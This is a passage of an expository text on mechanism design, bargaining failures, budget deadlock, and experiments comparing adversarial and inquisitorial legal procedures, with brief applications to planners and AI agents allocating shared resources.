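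Dividing goods is often easier than choosing a common plan, because each party may care only about its own share. This rules out many possible rankings, such as those of a clinic that would give up supplies to hurt a rival. Giving clinics equal shares and letting them choose in a fixed order are both strategy-proof, but these rules ignore how much a unit is worth to each clinic. Equal shares produce a total of 33.3 out of a possible 38. Choosing in the order A, B, C produces 38, but the order C, B, A produces 24. Planners who want to respond to need have to ask clinics about it, and people have gamed real formulas for allocating organs and school places.

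### Why bargainers miss worthwhile deals

If reports to a planner are unreliable, the parties could try bargaining among themselves. John Nash's classic 1950 theory of bargaining is optimistic because it assumes that the parties know each other's values. Nash required an agreement to waste nothing and to treat parties in identical positions alike. It also had to stay the same if a party measured its value in different units, or if options that the parties would not have chosen disappeared. Only the largest-product rule, applied to the parties' gains over their default outcomes, meets all four requirements.

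A party with a better default outcome therefore gets a larger share, as the clinic with the old contract did, even though the default never takes effect. This gives both sides a reason to spend money improving their own default, or worsening the other's, before they start bargaining. They still reach a deal, because both can see that it is better than no deal.

Real bargainers rarely know each other's values. Suppose North clinic owns a day of scanner time that South clinic wants to buy. The day is worth between $0 and $100 to each, every amount is equally likely, and each clinic knows only its own value. They should trade whenever South values the day more than North does. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can achieve this in equilibrium if both clinics may refuse to take part and nobody subsidizes them. The result holds for any two independent values whose ranges overlap,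 as long as every value within each range is possible.

Ausubel and colleagues use Groves's version of the payments to explain the obstacle. To make both clinics honest, the planner would charge South only what the day is worth to North and pay North what it is worth to South. Each clinic would then receive the entire gain from the sale. But the sale creates that gain only once, so an outsider has to supply the same amount again. In the scanner example, this subsidy averages $16.67, equal to the average gain from trading whenever South's value is higher. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other scheme can achieve the same trades with a smaller average subsidy.

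Without a subsidy, the clinics lose part of the gain from trade. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a game in which both sides submit sealed prices and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In the best equilibrium of the scanner example, North asks for $25 plus two-thirds of its value, and South offers $8.33 plus two-thirds of its value. If the day is worth $40 to North and $60 to South, North asks for $51.67 and South offers $48.33, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $20. They trade only if South values the day at least $25 more than North does.

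About 44% of the worthwhile sales fail under this rule. They are the least valuable ones, so the clinics lose only about 16% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other voluntary and unsubsidized procedure does better on average. That limit assumes bargainers shade their offers by the amount that benefits them most, so more candid people or AI agents would lose less.

A planner can get the same result from honest reports by ordering a sale only when the reported values differ by at least $25. But when North reports $40 and South reports $60, the planner has to turn down a gain of $20 that all three know about. If the clinics expect the planner to relent, they will shade their reports again. Ausubel and colleagues see this as a weakness of the theory, because it "allows too much commitment."

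### How a planner can reduce the loss

One way to reduce the loss is to make participation compulsory. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite earlier work by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, who showed that a planner can reach the efficient outcome without a subsidy if it can make parties take part even when they expect to lose. An employer dividing computing time among its own teams can require this. Independent clinics or companies can refuse to take part, so a planner serving them lacks this advantage over bargaining.

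If two parties own an asset jointly and their values follow the same pattern as in the scanner example, an efficient voluntary procedure exists as long as neither owns more than about 79%. A part owner doesn't know in advance whether it will buy or sell, which weakens its reason to exaggerate in either direction. No such procedure exists if one party owns everything, so Ausubel and colleagues conclude that giving the whole asset to a random winner is inefficient even if the winner can resell it.

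A larger market also reduces inefficiency. Ausubel and colleagues cite a model with equal numbers of buyers and sellers in which doubling the number of traders cuts it to roughly a quarter.

A planner with less information can set a price. At $50, North and South trade only if North's value is below $50 and South's is above it. The clinics only have to answer yes or no, and the trades capture 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% under the best procedure. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) finds that fixed prices lose at most half of the possible gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

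All of these planners are impartial, but Myerson and Satterthwaite also considered a broker who controls the sale and wants to maximize profit. In the scanner example, this broker allows a sale only if the values differ by at least $50. Half of the possible gains are then lost, and the broker keeps half of what remains. An AI planner with a stake in the outcome, such as a fee for the company that runs it, could do worse than the clinics' own sealed offers.

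The impossibility result has exceptions besides subsidies and compulsion. If North's value can't exceed $40 and South's can't be below $60, both will accept any price between those amounts. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however much money it has. They found that efficient trade is then possible if the parties' preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information.

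### Why agreement can come late

Sealed offers lead to a sale at once or not at all. In longer negotiations, a party may hold out to prove that it can wait. Ausubel and colleagues note that the impossibility result also covers bargaining over time, so part of the loss may come from delay.

*Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) examines governments that let debt and inflation grow although everyone agrees that taxes must rise. It explains the delay as a war of attrition, in which the delay hurts both sides until one gives in. One group will have to pay more than half of the new taxes, and each hopes that the other will give in first. Neither group knows how much the delay is hurting the other.

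A group concedes when the cost of waiting a little longer equals the expected gain, which is the chance that the rival will concede in that time multiplied by what the group would save if it did. Suppose two departments must close a $12 million gap, and the one that concedes will pay $9 million and the other $3 million. Winning is then worth $6 million. If waiting costs a department $300,000 a month, it should hold out as long as the chance of the rival conceding that month is above 5%. If the split is $7.2 million and $4.8 million, winning is worth only $2.4 million, and the department should hold out only while that chance is above 12.5%. With equal shares, neither side gains by waiting, so both agree at once.

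Delay therefore lasts longer when the burden is more unequal and ends sooner when waiting hurts more. Alesina and Drazen add that measures that make inflation easier to bear, such as linking wages to prices, can postpone a settlement. If everyone knows which group suffers most from the delay, that group concedes immediately. A single decision maker who bears the whole cost also acts immediately, which is this theory's strongest argument for a planner.

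But the model fixes the unequal shares in advance. Groups that were free to negotiate the split could settle on equal shares and avoid the delay. Ausubel and colleagues note that an efficient agreement is still possible when the only uncertainty is about how much each side loses by waiting. A mediator who persuades both sides to accept an even split might therefore end a deadlock as quickly as a planner would.

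Alesina and Drazen's main historical example is France after the First World War. In 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20% across the board. Conservatives wanted more indirect taxes and socialists wanted a tax on capital, and together they blocked the plan. Eighteen months of inaction followed, with rising inflation and capital flight. Prime Minister Raymond Poincaré stabilized the budget in 1926 with a program much like the one he had tried in 1924. The same reasoning could apply to late budgets in other legislatures.

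Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, tested the theory on a large sample of countries. Governments were more likely to stabilize during a crisis, just after taking office, or if they had a large majority, a presidential system, or an executive facing fewer constraints. This fits the idea that concentrated authority shortens deadlocks, although countries with strong governments may differ in many other ways.

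Faster decisions were not necessarily fairer. Alesina and Drazen observe that stabilization often came when one side had become politically dominant, and that the weaker groups sometimes bore much of the cost. Poincaré's program, for example, raised indirect taxes and the income tax on the lower middle class, and substantially cut tax rates for the richest.

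## Experiments and random assignment in legal procedure

Theories of advocacy depend on assumptions about how hard people will search for evidence and how judges will interpret silence. Psychologists and economists have tested some of these assumptions by staging disputes in laboratories, where they can keep the case fixed and change only the procedure. A few courts and legal aid offices have also assigned lawyers more or less at random, which lets researchers measure how much a better advocate helps a client in a real case.

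### Can two presenters offset a judge's prejudice?

Thibaut and Walker ran the first of these experiments with a graduate student, E. Allan Lind, six years before they published their theory of procedure. Fuller had argued that hearing two opposed advocates keeps a decision maker from settling too quickly on a familiar explanation. In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972), the three researchers tested this claim on college students, who acted as judges in the case of a man who had used force against an attacker in a tavern.

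The students heard 50 short statements of fact, half suggesting that the force was lawful self-defense and half that it wasn't. Beforehand, the researchers had prejudiced some students by reading them a series of cases in which similar behavior was mostly unlawful. Some students heard one person read all 50 statements, while others heard a "prosecution" and a "defense" read 25 each.

Prejudiced students convicted significantly more often after hearing a single presenter, but the number of presenters made no significant difference for other students. Diamond and Zeisel (1977), in *Book Review*, suggested that listeners expect an adversary to slant things and discount what they hear, but are less wary of someone who seems neutral. If so, the finding matters for any planner that already has an opinion of a party, for instance because a clinic exaggerated last year.

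The experiment provides little evidence about accuracy, however. As the legal scholar Mirjan Damaska pointed out in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), the students never weighed evidence. They heard facts that they were apparently supposed to accept, which is closer to listening to closing arguments than to questioning witnesses. The researchers also had no independent standard for whether the force was lawful, so the students who followed their prejudice, rather than those who resisted it, may have been right. A procedure that produces fewer false convictions doesn't necessarily produce fewer errors overall.

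Damaska's other complaint was that the single-presenter version left out the inquisitorial judge. A continental judge reads a file on the case before the trial and does most of the questioning, while the students only listened. Damaska also saw this preparation as the method's main weakness. A judge needs to know something about a case to ask sensible questions, so he or she forms a theory early and may then be more receptive to answers that fit it. The experiment tested neither the benefit of asking questions nor the risk of this bias.

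### How hard advocates search when the facts go against them

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) studied lawyers rather than judges in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*. They asked 104 first-year law students to investigate a similar tavern fight, in which a man had stabbed his friend with a piece of glass. The students had five chances to buy facts with points, and each extra fact required more points than the last. They believed their remaining points would help determine their pay.

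Half of the students were advocates, whose pay depended partly on a favorable verdict. The other half were neutral. They were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The researchers controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found would favor the client (or, for neutral students, a designated party).

| Share of favorable facts | Average bought by advocates | Average bought by neutral students |
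|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

The only statistically reliable difference is in the top row, where advocates who seemed to be losing bought 28% more facts than neutral students did. Other advocates searched no harder than the neutral students, and judging by the averages, those with a strong case may even have stopped early.

This fits Dewatripont and Tirole's theory better than it first appears, because the incentives differ. In their theory, a neutral investigator stops investigating early because a split decision pays nothing. The neutral students here earned the same whatever the verdict, and they still spent their own points on facts.

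The students then chose which facts to show the judge. Advocates left out nearly everything that hurt their client, while neutral students passed on roughly the mix they had found. Lind and colleagues matched students into pairs to see what a judge would receive from both sides. The number of different facts was about the same for every kind of pair, between 18 and 20, but the balance of those facts varied with the kind of pair.

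| Pair | Balance found | Balance presented |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral students | 25–75 | About 25–75 |
| Two advocates | 50–50 | About 50–50 |
| Two advocates | 25–75 | About 36–64 |
| One advocate (first number) and one neutral student | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One advocate (first number) and one neutral student | 25–75 | About 33–67 |
| One advocate (first number) and one neutral student | 75–25 | 88–12 |

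With two advocates, the one who was behind searched harder, which made a lopsided case look closer than it was. Lind and colleagues saw this extra searching as possible protection against early evidence that was misleading by chance. But if the early evidence is accurate, the extra searching hides how strong the better case is.

The figures give a rough estimate of when the protection is worth having. Suppose the evidence found so far is 25–75. If the full evidence would be 50–50, two neutral investigators mislead the judge by 25 points and two advocates by only 14. If the full evidence is also 25–75, neutral investigators are exactly right and advocates are off by 11. On average, advocates come closer only if the early evidence is misleading more than half the time. That threshold is lower if one large error is much worse than several small ones. For instance, it falls to 22% if the harm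 grows with the square of the error.

In the mixed pairs, the party with the only advocate consistently benefited. In a workplace, a team that brings its own agent could gain a similar advantage over teams that rely on a shared one.

All of these results come from small groups, with eight or ten students in each condition and five to ten reconstructed pairs. Diamond and Zeisel also doubted that real lawyers would respond to bad news by working harder. Each student had only one case, while an overworked public defender with a weak case can seek a plea bargain and spend the time on a more promising client. An advocate for one party might also have no other case, but an agent with several tasks and one computation budget would face the same choice as the public defender.

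### Who knows about the damaging fact

Economists later tested whether a procedure brings out a fact that somebody wants to hide, which neither of these experiments had done. They ran a series of games in which one participant, "Mr. Right," deserved to win, and the other, "Mr. Wrong," deserved to lose and had information that would prove it.

The results depended on what Mr. Right knew. Suppose North and South clinics both claim a $10,000 repair grant, and South should lose because a charity has already paid for its repairs. If only South knows about the charity, the information is private. If North doesn't know about the payment but has a clue, such as having seen the charity's van outside South's building, the information is correlated.

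Block, Parker and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, found that inquisitorial procedure revealed more hidden facts and produced more accurate decisions when information was private, but that adversarial procedure did better on both when information was correlated. Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022), in *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems*, note that the experiment's games used extreme forms of both procedures. The referee was either completely passive until the decision or in complete control of the inquiry.

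A clue helps by narrowing what the questioner has to ask about. If there are ten possible reasons to disqualify South and time to ask about three, a questioner without a clue finds the right one 30% of the time. If knowing about the van narrows the possibilities to three, North's advocate finds it every time, while a judge who doesn't know about the van still finds it 30% of the time.

The judge's advantage when nobody has a clue to follow is harder to explain. Perhaps a judge with no stake asks both clinics to account for all their income, while North's advocate spends the time promoting North. A planner could get some of the advocates' advantage by asking each party what it suspects about the others before questioning anyone.

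The result refines Milgrom and Roberts's point that a rival has to have the missing fact, because a hint can be enough if the rival controls the questions. On the computing cluster, Nadia's projections were private, but a record of how many tokens her earlier runs had used would have given the other three researchers a hint.

In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, a working paper published in revised form in 2004, Block and Parker (2000) used some of the same data to study decisions in hearings where no one revealed the decisive fact. In Shin's model, an adversarial judge should have the advantage in these cases, because silence from the better-informed party is a reason to rule against it. The participants didn't reason that way, and Guerra and colleagues report that inquisitorial decisions were more accurate when the facts stayed hidden.

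Adversarial decision makers were also more likely to split the money equally, as Dewatripont and Tirole had predicted. Because one party deserved the whole amount, an equal split of $100 is always off by $50. A referee who gives all of it to the party more likely to deserve it, and is right 60% of the time, is off by $100 in the other 40% of cases, or $40 on average. Splitting is therefore better only if large errors do disproportionate harm.

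Competition between witnesses can still be useful. Guerra and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Boudreau and McCubbins in which two competing experts were more inclined to tell the truth and jurors made better decisions. The results probably differ because of who holds the facts. When two experts both know the answer, each can expose the other, but Mr. Right in the private-information game had nothing to expose.

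### Which procedure people think is fair

A decision that the parties reject may be hard to enforce, so their opinion of the procedure matters even if it doesn't show how accurate the procedure is. In *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts of Interest*, 111 male undergraduates believed they were accused of something they knew they hadn't done. They considered an adversarial hearing fairer than a nonadversarial one.

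People who grew up without adversarial courts share this preference. Diamond and Zeisel describe an experiment in which students from the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred adversarial presentation. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, concluded that experimental subjects invariably make this choice, whichever system they are used to at home. Diamond and Zeisel were impressed by the agreement across countries, but wondered whether college students are less willing than other people to hand a decision to an authority.

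In another of the experiments they reviewed, Thibaut and Walker separated three features of adversarial procedure: there are two lawyers, each is on the client's side, and the client chooses the lawyer. Each feature raised participants' satisfaction by the same amount, while observers cared only that there were two lawyers. Whether the judge was active or passive had no effect on how just the procedure seemed, although the researchers had expected participants to feel less in control with an active judge. A planner might therefore be able to question the parties closely without losing their trust, as long as they have someone to speak for them.

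People may consider one procedure fairer and another more accurate. In *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, Sevier (2014) reported two studies of civil and criminal disputes. Participants thought the adversarial system produced more justice but less truth than the inquisitorial system. Their ratings of the adversarial system depended heavily on who had won, while their ratings of the inquisitorial system did not. Polling only the winners would therefore make advocates look more accurate than they are.

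In *Redesigning the Science Court*, an article on resolving scientific disputes, Sevier (2014) found that litigants preferred a court that combined features of the adversarial and inquisitorial systems to the alternatives. In Sevier's 2020 experiments, people were more willing to accept a tribunal and its decision when the procedure suited the purpose of the dispute, such as an inquisitorial procedure for a question about facts. Sevier measured public acceptance, not whether the decisions were right. Still, the results favor using an inquiry to determine how many tokens a job needs and a hearing to decide whose job should come first.

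### What a trial costs, and who avoids one

Advocates also cost money, and Guerra and colleagues measured how much more the parties spend when the judge does less. Their 234 subjects, mostly undergraduates in Lausanne, played doctors and patients in a malpractice game. A doctor could pay to be careful, which cut the chance of harming the patient from 50% to 10%. If the patient was harmed, the patient sued for 100 units of the game's currency, and both sides decided how much to spend on the trial.

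The judge's own inquiry gave a head start to whichever party was in the right. The head start was 20 in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial version. In the adversarial version, then, a careful doctor won unless the patient outspent the doctor by at least 20.

When the parties could not settle, each spent an average of 53.1 units under the adversarial version and 40.6 under the inquisitorial one. Two adversarial litigants together therefore spent about 106 units in a dispute over 100. The theory predicted only 40 units each under the adversarial version and 15 each under the inquisitorial one. Spending fell as the subjects gained experience, so newcomers may waste more than professionals would.

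The expense of adversarial trials had the benefit of encouraging settlement. In a second version of the game, the parties could settle before trial, and 51% of adversarial disputes settled, compared with 43.5% of inquisitorial ones. When a trial is expensive, there are more deals that both sides would prefer to it. In theory, the range of settlements that both sides should have accepted was 80 units wide under the adversarial procedure and 30 under the inquisitorial one, so a gain of 7.5 percentage points is modest.

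The adversarial version led to more settlements, but not enough to offset its higher trial spending. Parties who failed to settle spent 74.6 units each under the adversarial version and 50.9 under the inquisitorial one. Counting the disputes that settled before trial, average trial spending per dispute was about 73 units in the adversarial version and 58 in the inquisitorial one.

Doctors also tended to be more careful under the inquisitorial version, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Careful doctors won more often under that version, so doctors had more to gain from taking care.

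That greater accuracy is largely an assumption of the design. No person played the judge, and the head start always went to the party who deserved it. A real judge can mistakenly give the head start to the wrong party, and a larger head start then reduces accuracy. The experiment is better evidence about spending and settlement, which depended on the subjects' own choices.

### What taking a side does to judgment

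A judge can correct for an advocate's deliberate exaggeration, as the arbiter in Emons and Fluet's model does, but sincere misjudgment is harder to correct for. People seem to start misjudging a case in this way soon after they learn which side they are on.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment based on a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993), in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, gave students the role of plaintiff or defendant and the same case file. The students guessed what a judge would award and then tried to negotiate a settlement. If they failed, the judge's actual award applied, and delay was costly for both sides. The plaintiffs' guesses were about $14,500 higher than the defendants', even though accurate guesses earned a bonus. Pairs whose guesses were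 further apart were less likely to settle.

This didn't prove that bias caused the deadlocks, because stubborn people might make extreme guesses and also refuse to compromise. So Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, varied when the students learned their roles.

| When students learned their role | Gap between the two sides' guesses | Negotiations that failed |
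|---|---|---|
| Before reading the file | $18,555 | 28% |
| After reading the file | $6,936 | 6% |

The roles, facts and money at stake were the same for both groups. Students who knew their role from the start apparently read the file as partisans, while those who learned it later had already formed an opinion.

Deadlock in the experiment had a cause other than the private information in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model. Both sides had read the same pages and still disagreed about what those pages implied, so sharing all the facts would not have been enough to prevent deadlock.

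Those students played the parties and predicted a sum that depended on the facts of an accident. Spamann (2024) found the same bias on a question of law among law students acting as advocates, after 40 minutes or less of work. A reminder to step back and answer as a "neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect. Longer acquaintance with both sides' arguments does not cure the bias either. Spamann cites a 2012 study in which Eigen and Listokin found it at the end of a moot court competition, when the median student had spent more than 30 hours on the case.

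Asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case may help more than telling them to be neutral. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff had some bargainers do this before negotiating. Only 4% of these negotiations failed, compared with 35% in the control group. An instruction to be neutral gives people no specific task, and many probably think they already are neutral. Listing weaknesses makes them look at the evidence they passed over. An organization that divides its budget through advocates could combine the two successful methods by having everyone study the requests before learning which team they will represent, then write down the best objections to that team's request.

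Professionals who are supposed to be impartial show a similar effect. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues studied psychologists and psychiatrists who assess how dangerous sex offenders are (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013). According to UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom*, 118 experts attended two days of real training and agreed in return to do paid work on what they thought was a large batch of files. When they came back, each met a lawyer who appeared to work for either the prosecution or the defense. They all then scored the same four offenders.

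Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which means the average prosecution expert gave a higher score than about 80% of defense experts. The effect was stronger on the scale that called for more personal judgment than on the one that relied mostly on recorded facts such as age and past convictions. An agency that wants consistent answers from partisan sources should therefore ask for facts that can be counted.

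The experiment shows that hiring one expert per side can create a disagreement when the evidence gives no reason for one. It had no group of experts who worked for neither side, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defense's too low, or both.

Taking a side also changes what people think of their opponents. USC Gould describes an experiment in which investigators distrusted the person who was supposedly investigating for the other side, and expected that person to distrust them. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, treats all these effects as one broad phenomenon, in which a partisan role skews how people interpret evidence, what they believe and what they decide. Advocates who distrust each other may check each other's claims more carefully, but they may also turn down an honest offer.

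### When one side has a better lawyer

Laboratory experiments usually give both sides equal resources, but real parties seldom have them. Stronger cases and richer clients may attract better lawyers, so comparing clients who had good lawyers with clients who had bad ones doesn't show what the lawyers contributed unless lawyers are assigned at random.

For years, Philadelphia assigned about one in five murder defendants who could not afford a lawyer to its public defenders, and the rest to court-appointed private lawyers. The assignment was effectively random, which made it close to an ideal experiment. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, found that, compared with appointed lawyers, public defenders reduced the murder conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62%, and expected prison time by 24%.

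Both groups had qualified lawyers, so these differences are between two kinds of representation. Anderson and Heaton attributed the gap partly to how the city organized and paid the private lawyers, who received low flat fees, worked largely alone, and depended on judges for future appointments. The public defenders worked in teams and had investigators on staff. An advocate who is certain of a flat fee has little reason to search for evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole intended rewards for winning to solve this problem.

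Later research points the same way, though the effects differ in size. In *Make or Buy?*, Shem-Tov (2022) compared co-defendants in San Francisco who had different kinds of lawyer. Public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of sentences by 10%. In *The Effects of Holistic Defense on Criminal Justice Outcomes* (2019), Anderson, Buenaventura and Heaton compared two defender organizations in the Bronx, using more than half a million cases. One assigned social workers and other specialists as well as lawyers. Its clients were convicted just as often, but they were 16% less likely to go to jail or prison, and their expected sentences were 24% shorter.

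In civil cases, many people have no lawyer, and the effects of giving them one are much less consistent. The legal scholar D. James Greiner and his coauthors persuaded legal aid providers to choose clients by lottery. The providers already had to turn people away, so the lottery did not reduce the number they helped.

Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, studied 207 people in disputes over unemployment benefits. A Harvard student legal aid clinic offered to represent some of them. About 76% of those who received the offer won, compared with 72% of those who didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The offer also delayed the decision by about two weeks, a real burden for someone living without a paycheck.

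This is weaker evidence against lawyers than it may seem. With about 200 people, the margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. Many people who did not receive the offer found representation elsewhere. The lottery also covered only people who had contacted the clinic, and they may have been unusually capable of handling their own cases.

*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) reports a trial involving tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts district court. All the tenants received some help, such as instruction in filling out forms, and a lottery determined who would also be offered full representation. About two-thirds of those offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. But the same researchers found no significant difference between full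 and limited help in a similar trial in a Massachusetts housing court, described in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (2012).

In the district court trial, the lottery made the two groups' cases alike on average, yet their success rates differed by about a third. If each case had one right outcome, at least a third of the cases would have come out wrong either with full representation or without it. We can't tell which from the trial, because nobody knew the right outcomes. Lawyers may have helped tenants with good defenses, or won extra time for tenants who had none. The same uncertainty applies to Philadelphia, where a lower conviction rate could mean that fewer innocent people went to prison or that more guilty people went free.

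Lawyers can help even when there is no opponent to defeat. In *Using random assignment to measure court accessibility for low-income divorce seekers*, Degnan, Ferriss, Greiner and Sommers (2021) used a lottery to offer free lawyers to low-income people in Philadelphia who wanted a divorce. Those offered a lawyer were much more likely to get divorced. Much of the lawyers' value came from helping people through a complicated procedure. A planner can create the same inequality by using a request form that only some teams know how to fill out.

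The judge's role may explain some of the variation. In the unemployment hearings, the officials questioned claimants themselves and were used to people without lawyers, so a lawyer had less to add. An active judge might therefore make up for unequal advocates, as the large head start did in the malpractice game. But the trials also differed in their clients, lawyers and kinds of dispute. To test the explanation properly, a court would have to randomly assign both the lawyer and the style of judging.

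## Evidence from public budgets: overspending and deadlock

Courts mostly work to establish facts about the past, whereas a government drawing up its budget has to divide a limited sum among competing claims, much as the three clinics do. Because governments do this every year, researchers can use public accounts to check whether more advocates lead to more spending and what happens when the advocates fail to agree.

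*The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), by Aaron Wildavsky, divides participants in budgeting into advocates of spending and guardians of the purse. An agriculture department asks for money for farms, and nobody expects it to point out that schools need the money more. A treasury or an appropriations committee is responsible for total spending and looks for cuts. Departments pad their requests because they expect cuts, and the guardians cut them knowing this. As in Emons and Fluet's model, a department that asks for exactly what it needs ends up with less.

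A guardian has a narrower job than a planner because they can hold down total spending without knowing whether farms or schools deserve the money more.

### Why departments that share the bill ask for too much

Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen (1981) explained why legislatures tend to overspend when nobody controls the total. Legislators want projects in their own districts, paid for out of national taxes. Each district gets the whole benefit of its project but pays only a fraction of the cost. This is a common-pool problem, like the one that leads fishing fleets to empty a shared fishery.

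Suppose three departments split all their costs equally, and a department that spends x gets a benefit worth 2√x. A little more spending is then worth 1/√x per unit to that department. Each unit costs the three departments 1 in total, so spending should stop when 1/√x falls to 1, at x = 1. But the department pays only a third of each unit, so it keeps asking for more until 1/√x falls to 1/3, at x = 9.

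| Own request | Request of each other department | Own benefit | Own share of the cost | Own net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 6 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 6.33 | −4.33 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 | −3 |

A department does better by asking for 9, whatever the other two do. When all three ask for 9, each one's net gain falls from 1 to minus 3. The damage grows quickly with the number of departments. With n departments, each asks for n² and has a net gain of 2n − n², so two departments break even and five lose 15 each.

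Nobody in this example lies and everybody can see the table, so more honest reports would not solve the problem, which differs from the one that kept the North and South clinics from trading scanner time. The problem arises because the departments decide separately. If they had to agree on the whole budget and could hold one another to it, all three would prefer to ask for 1. In *Do Large Cabinets Favor Large Governments?*, Schaltegger and Feld (2008) assume instead that ministers follow a norm under which everyone's projects get funded, and that they cannot easily pay one another to hold back. The common-pool problem is an argument against letting advocates draw separately on a shared budget. Advocates who must agree on the budget can avoid this problem, but they risk deadlock.

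The argument also assumes that each department keeps the benefits of its spending while all three share the cost. If a department's spending helped all three equally, as a vaccination program might, the department would weigh a third of the benefit against a third of the cost and ask for 1.

### Do larger cabinets spend more?

If the theory is right, governments with more ministers should spend more, other things being equal. Kontopoulos and Perotti (1999), in *Government Fragmentation and Fiscal Policy Outcomes*, tested this on 20 mostly rich countries from 1960 to 1995. They counted the parties in each governing coalition and the ministers with spending or economic portfolios, who numbered from 5 in Switzerland to 18 in Italy. They also measured how fast public spending rose as a share of GDP. They mainly compared each country with itself at other times, so lasting differences between countries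 should not have affected the results.

In a year without economic growth, each additional spending minister was associated with an extra rise in public spending of 0.18% of GDP. When the economy shrank by 5%, the figure was 0.23%. Taken literally, the first estimate implies that keeping two extra ministers through five years without growth would add 1.8% of GDP to public spending.

The average hides large differences between periods, however.

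| Period | Extra rise per additional spending minister (% of GDP a year) | Extra rise per additional coalition party (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–73 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 1974–83 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| 1984–95 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

Only the 0.24 and the 0.29 are statistically reliable, and the 0.29 is not reliable without Finland. Kontopoulos and Perotti suggest that every government in the 1970s was trying to contain spending after an economic shock from abroad, so success depended on how well it managed its ministers. In the 1980s the main choice was whether to cut deficits at all, and the coalition parties had to make that choice together. This explanation is plausible, but it was fitted to results they already had. The simple arithmetic of shared costs does not explain why the effect of ministers faded after 1983.

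Later studies support the general pattern. *Fragmented Fiscal Policy* (Perotti and Kontopoulos, 2002) again found that cabinet size mattered more than the number of parties, with the strongest effect on transfers such as pensions and benefits. *Cabinet structure and fiscal policy outcomes* (Wehner, 2010) studied 58 countries between 1975 and 1998 and found a strong link between the number of spending ministers and both deficits and spending.

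A link of this kind doesn't show which came first, because a government that plans to do more may appoint more ministers to do it. Switzerland's 26 cantons offer a better comparison, since they share a national government but set most of their own taxes and spending. Schaltegger and Feld found that between 1980 and 1998, cantons spent about 5% more for each additional minister, after allowing for income, population and several other differences. When they compared each canton only with itself over time, the figure fell to 0.4%, which could easily be due to chance.

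They prefer the larger figure because, they argue, cabinets hardly ever changed size, so a comparison within cantons removes the effect they want to measure. But the rarity of changes also weakens the larger figure. It depends mainly on differences between cantons, as Baskaran points out in *Coalition governments, cabinet size, and the common pool problem*, and something else about the cantons with large cabinets may explain their spending.

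Only three cantons changed the size of their cabinets during the period. All three went from nine ministers to seven.

| Canton and year of the cut | Yearly spending growth before | Yearly spending growth after | Change | Change in the average canton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern, 1989 | 2.5% | 1.8% | −0.8 points | +0.1 points |
| Appenzell Innerrhoden, 1995 | 1.4% | 1.0% | −0.3 points | −0.9 points |
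| Nidwalden, 1997 | −0.9% | 1.2% | +2.1 points | −1.1 points |

Spending growth slowed in Bern after it shrank its cabinet, as the theory predicts, but it slowed almost as much in neighboring Vaud, which did not change its cabinet. Bern's voters had demanded the smaller cabinet after auditors caught the government using public money for campaigns, so they might have forced spending down anyway. In Appenzell Innerrhoden, growth slowed less than in the average canton. In Nidwalden, it sped up, although ministers there took on longer hours at the same time, and Schaltegger and Feld had only one year of growth to measure.

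They also tested whether cabinet size and three other features of cantonal politics were independent of other influences on spending, and report that the tests did not reject this assumption. Yet the p-values in their table are 0.000, which normally means that a test has firmly rejected the assumption. Large cabinets and large budgets are correlated in Switzerland, but the evidence that one causes the other is weak.

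### More legislators do not reliably mean more spending

Weingast and colleagues wrote about legislators rather than ministers, and researchers have tested that version of the theory far more often. *The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending* (2022), a meta-analysis of thirty articles, found no robust evidence that a larger legislature raises or lowers public spending.

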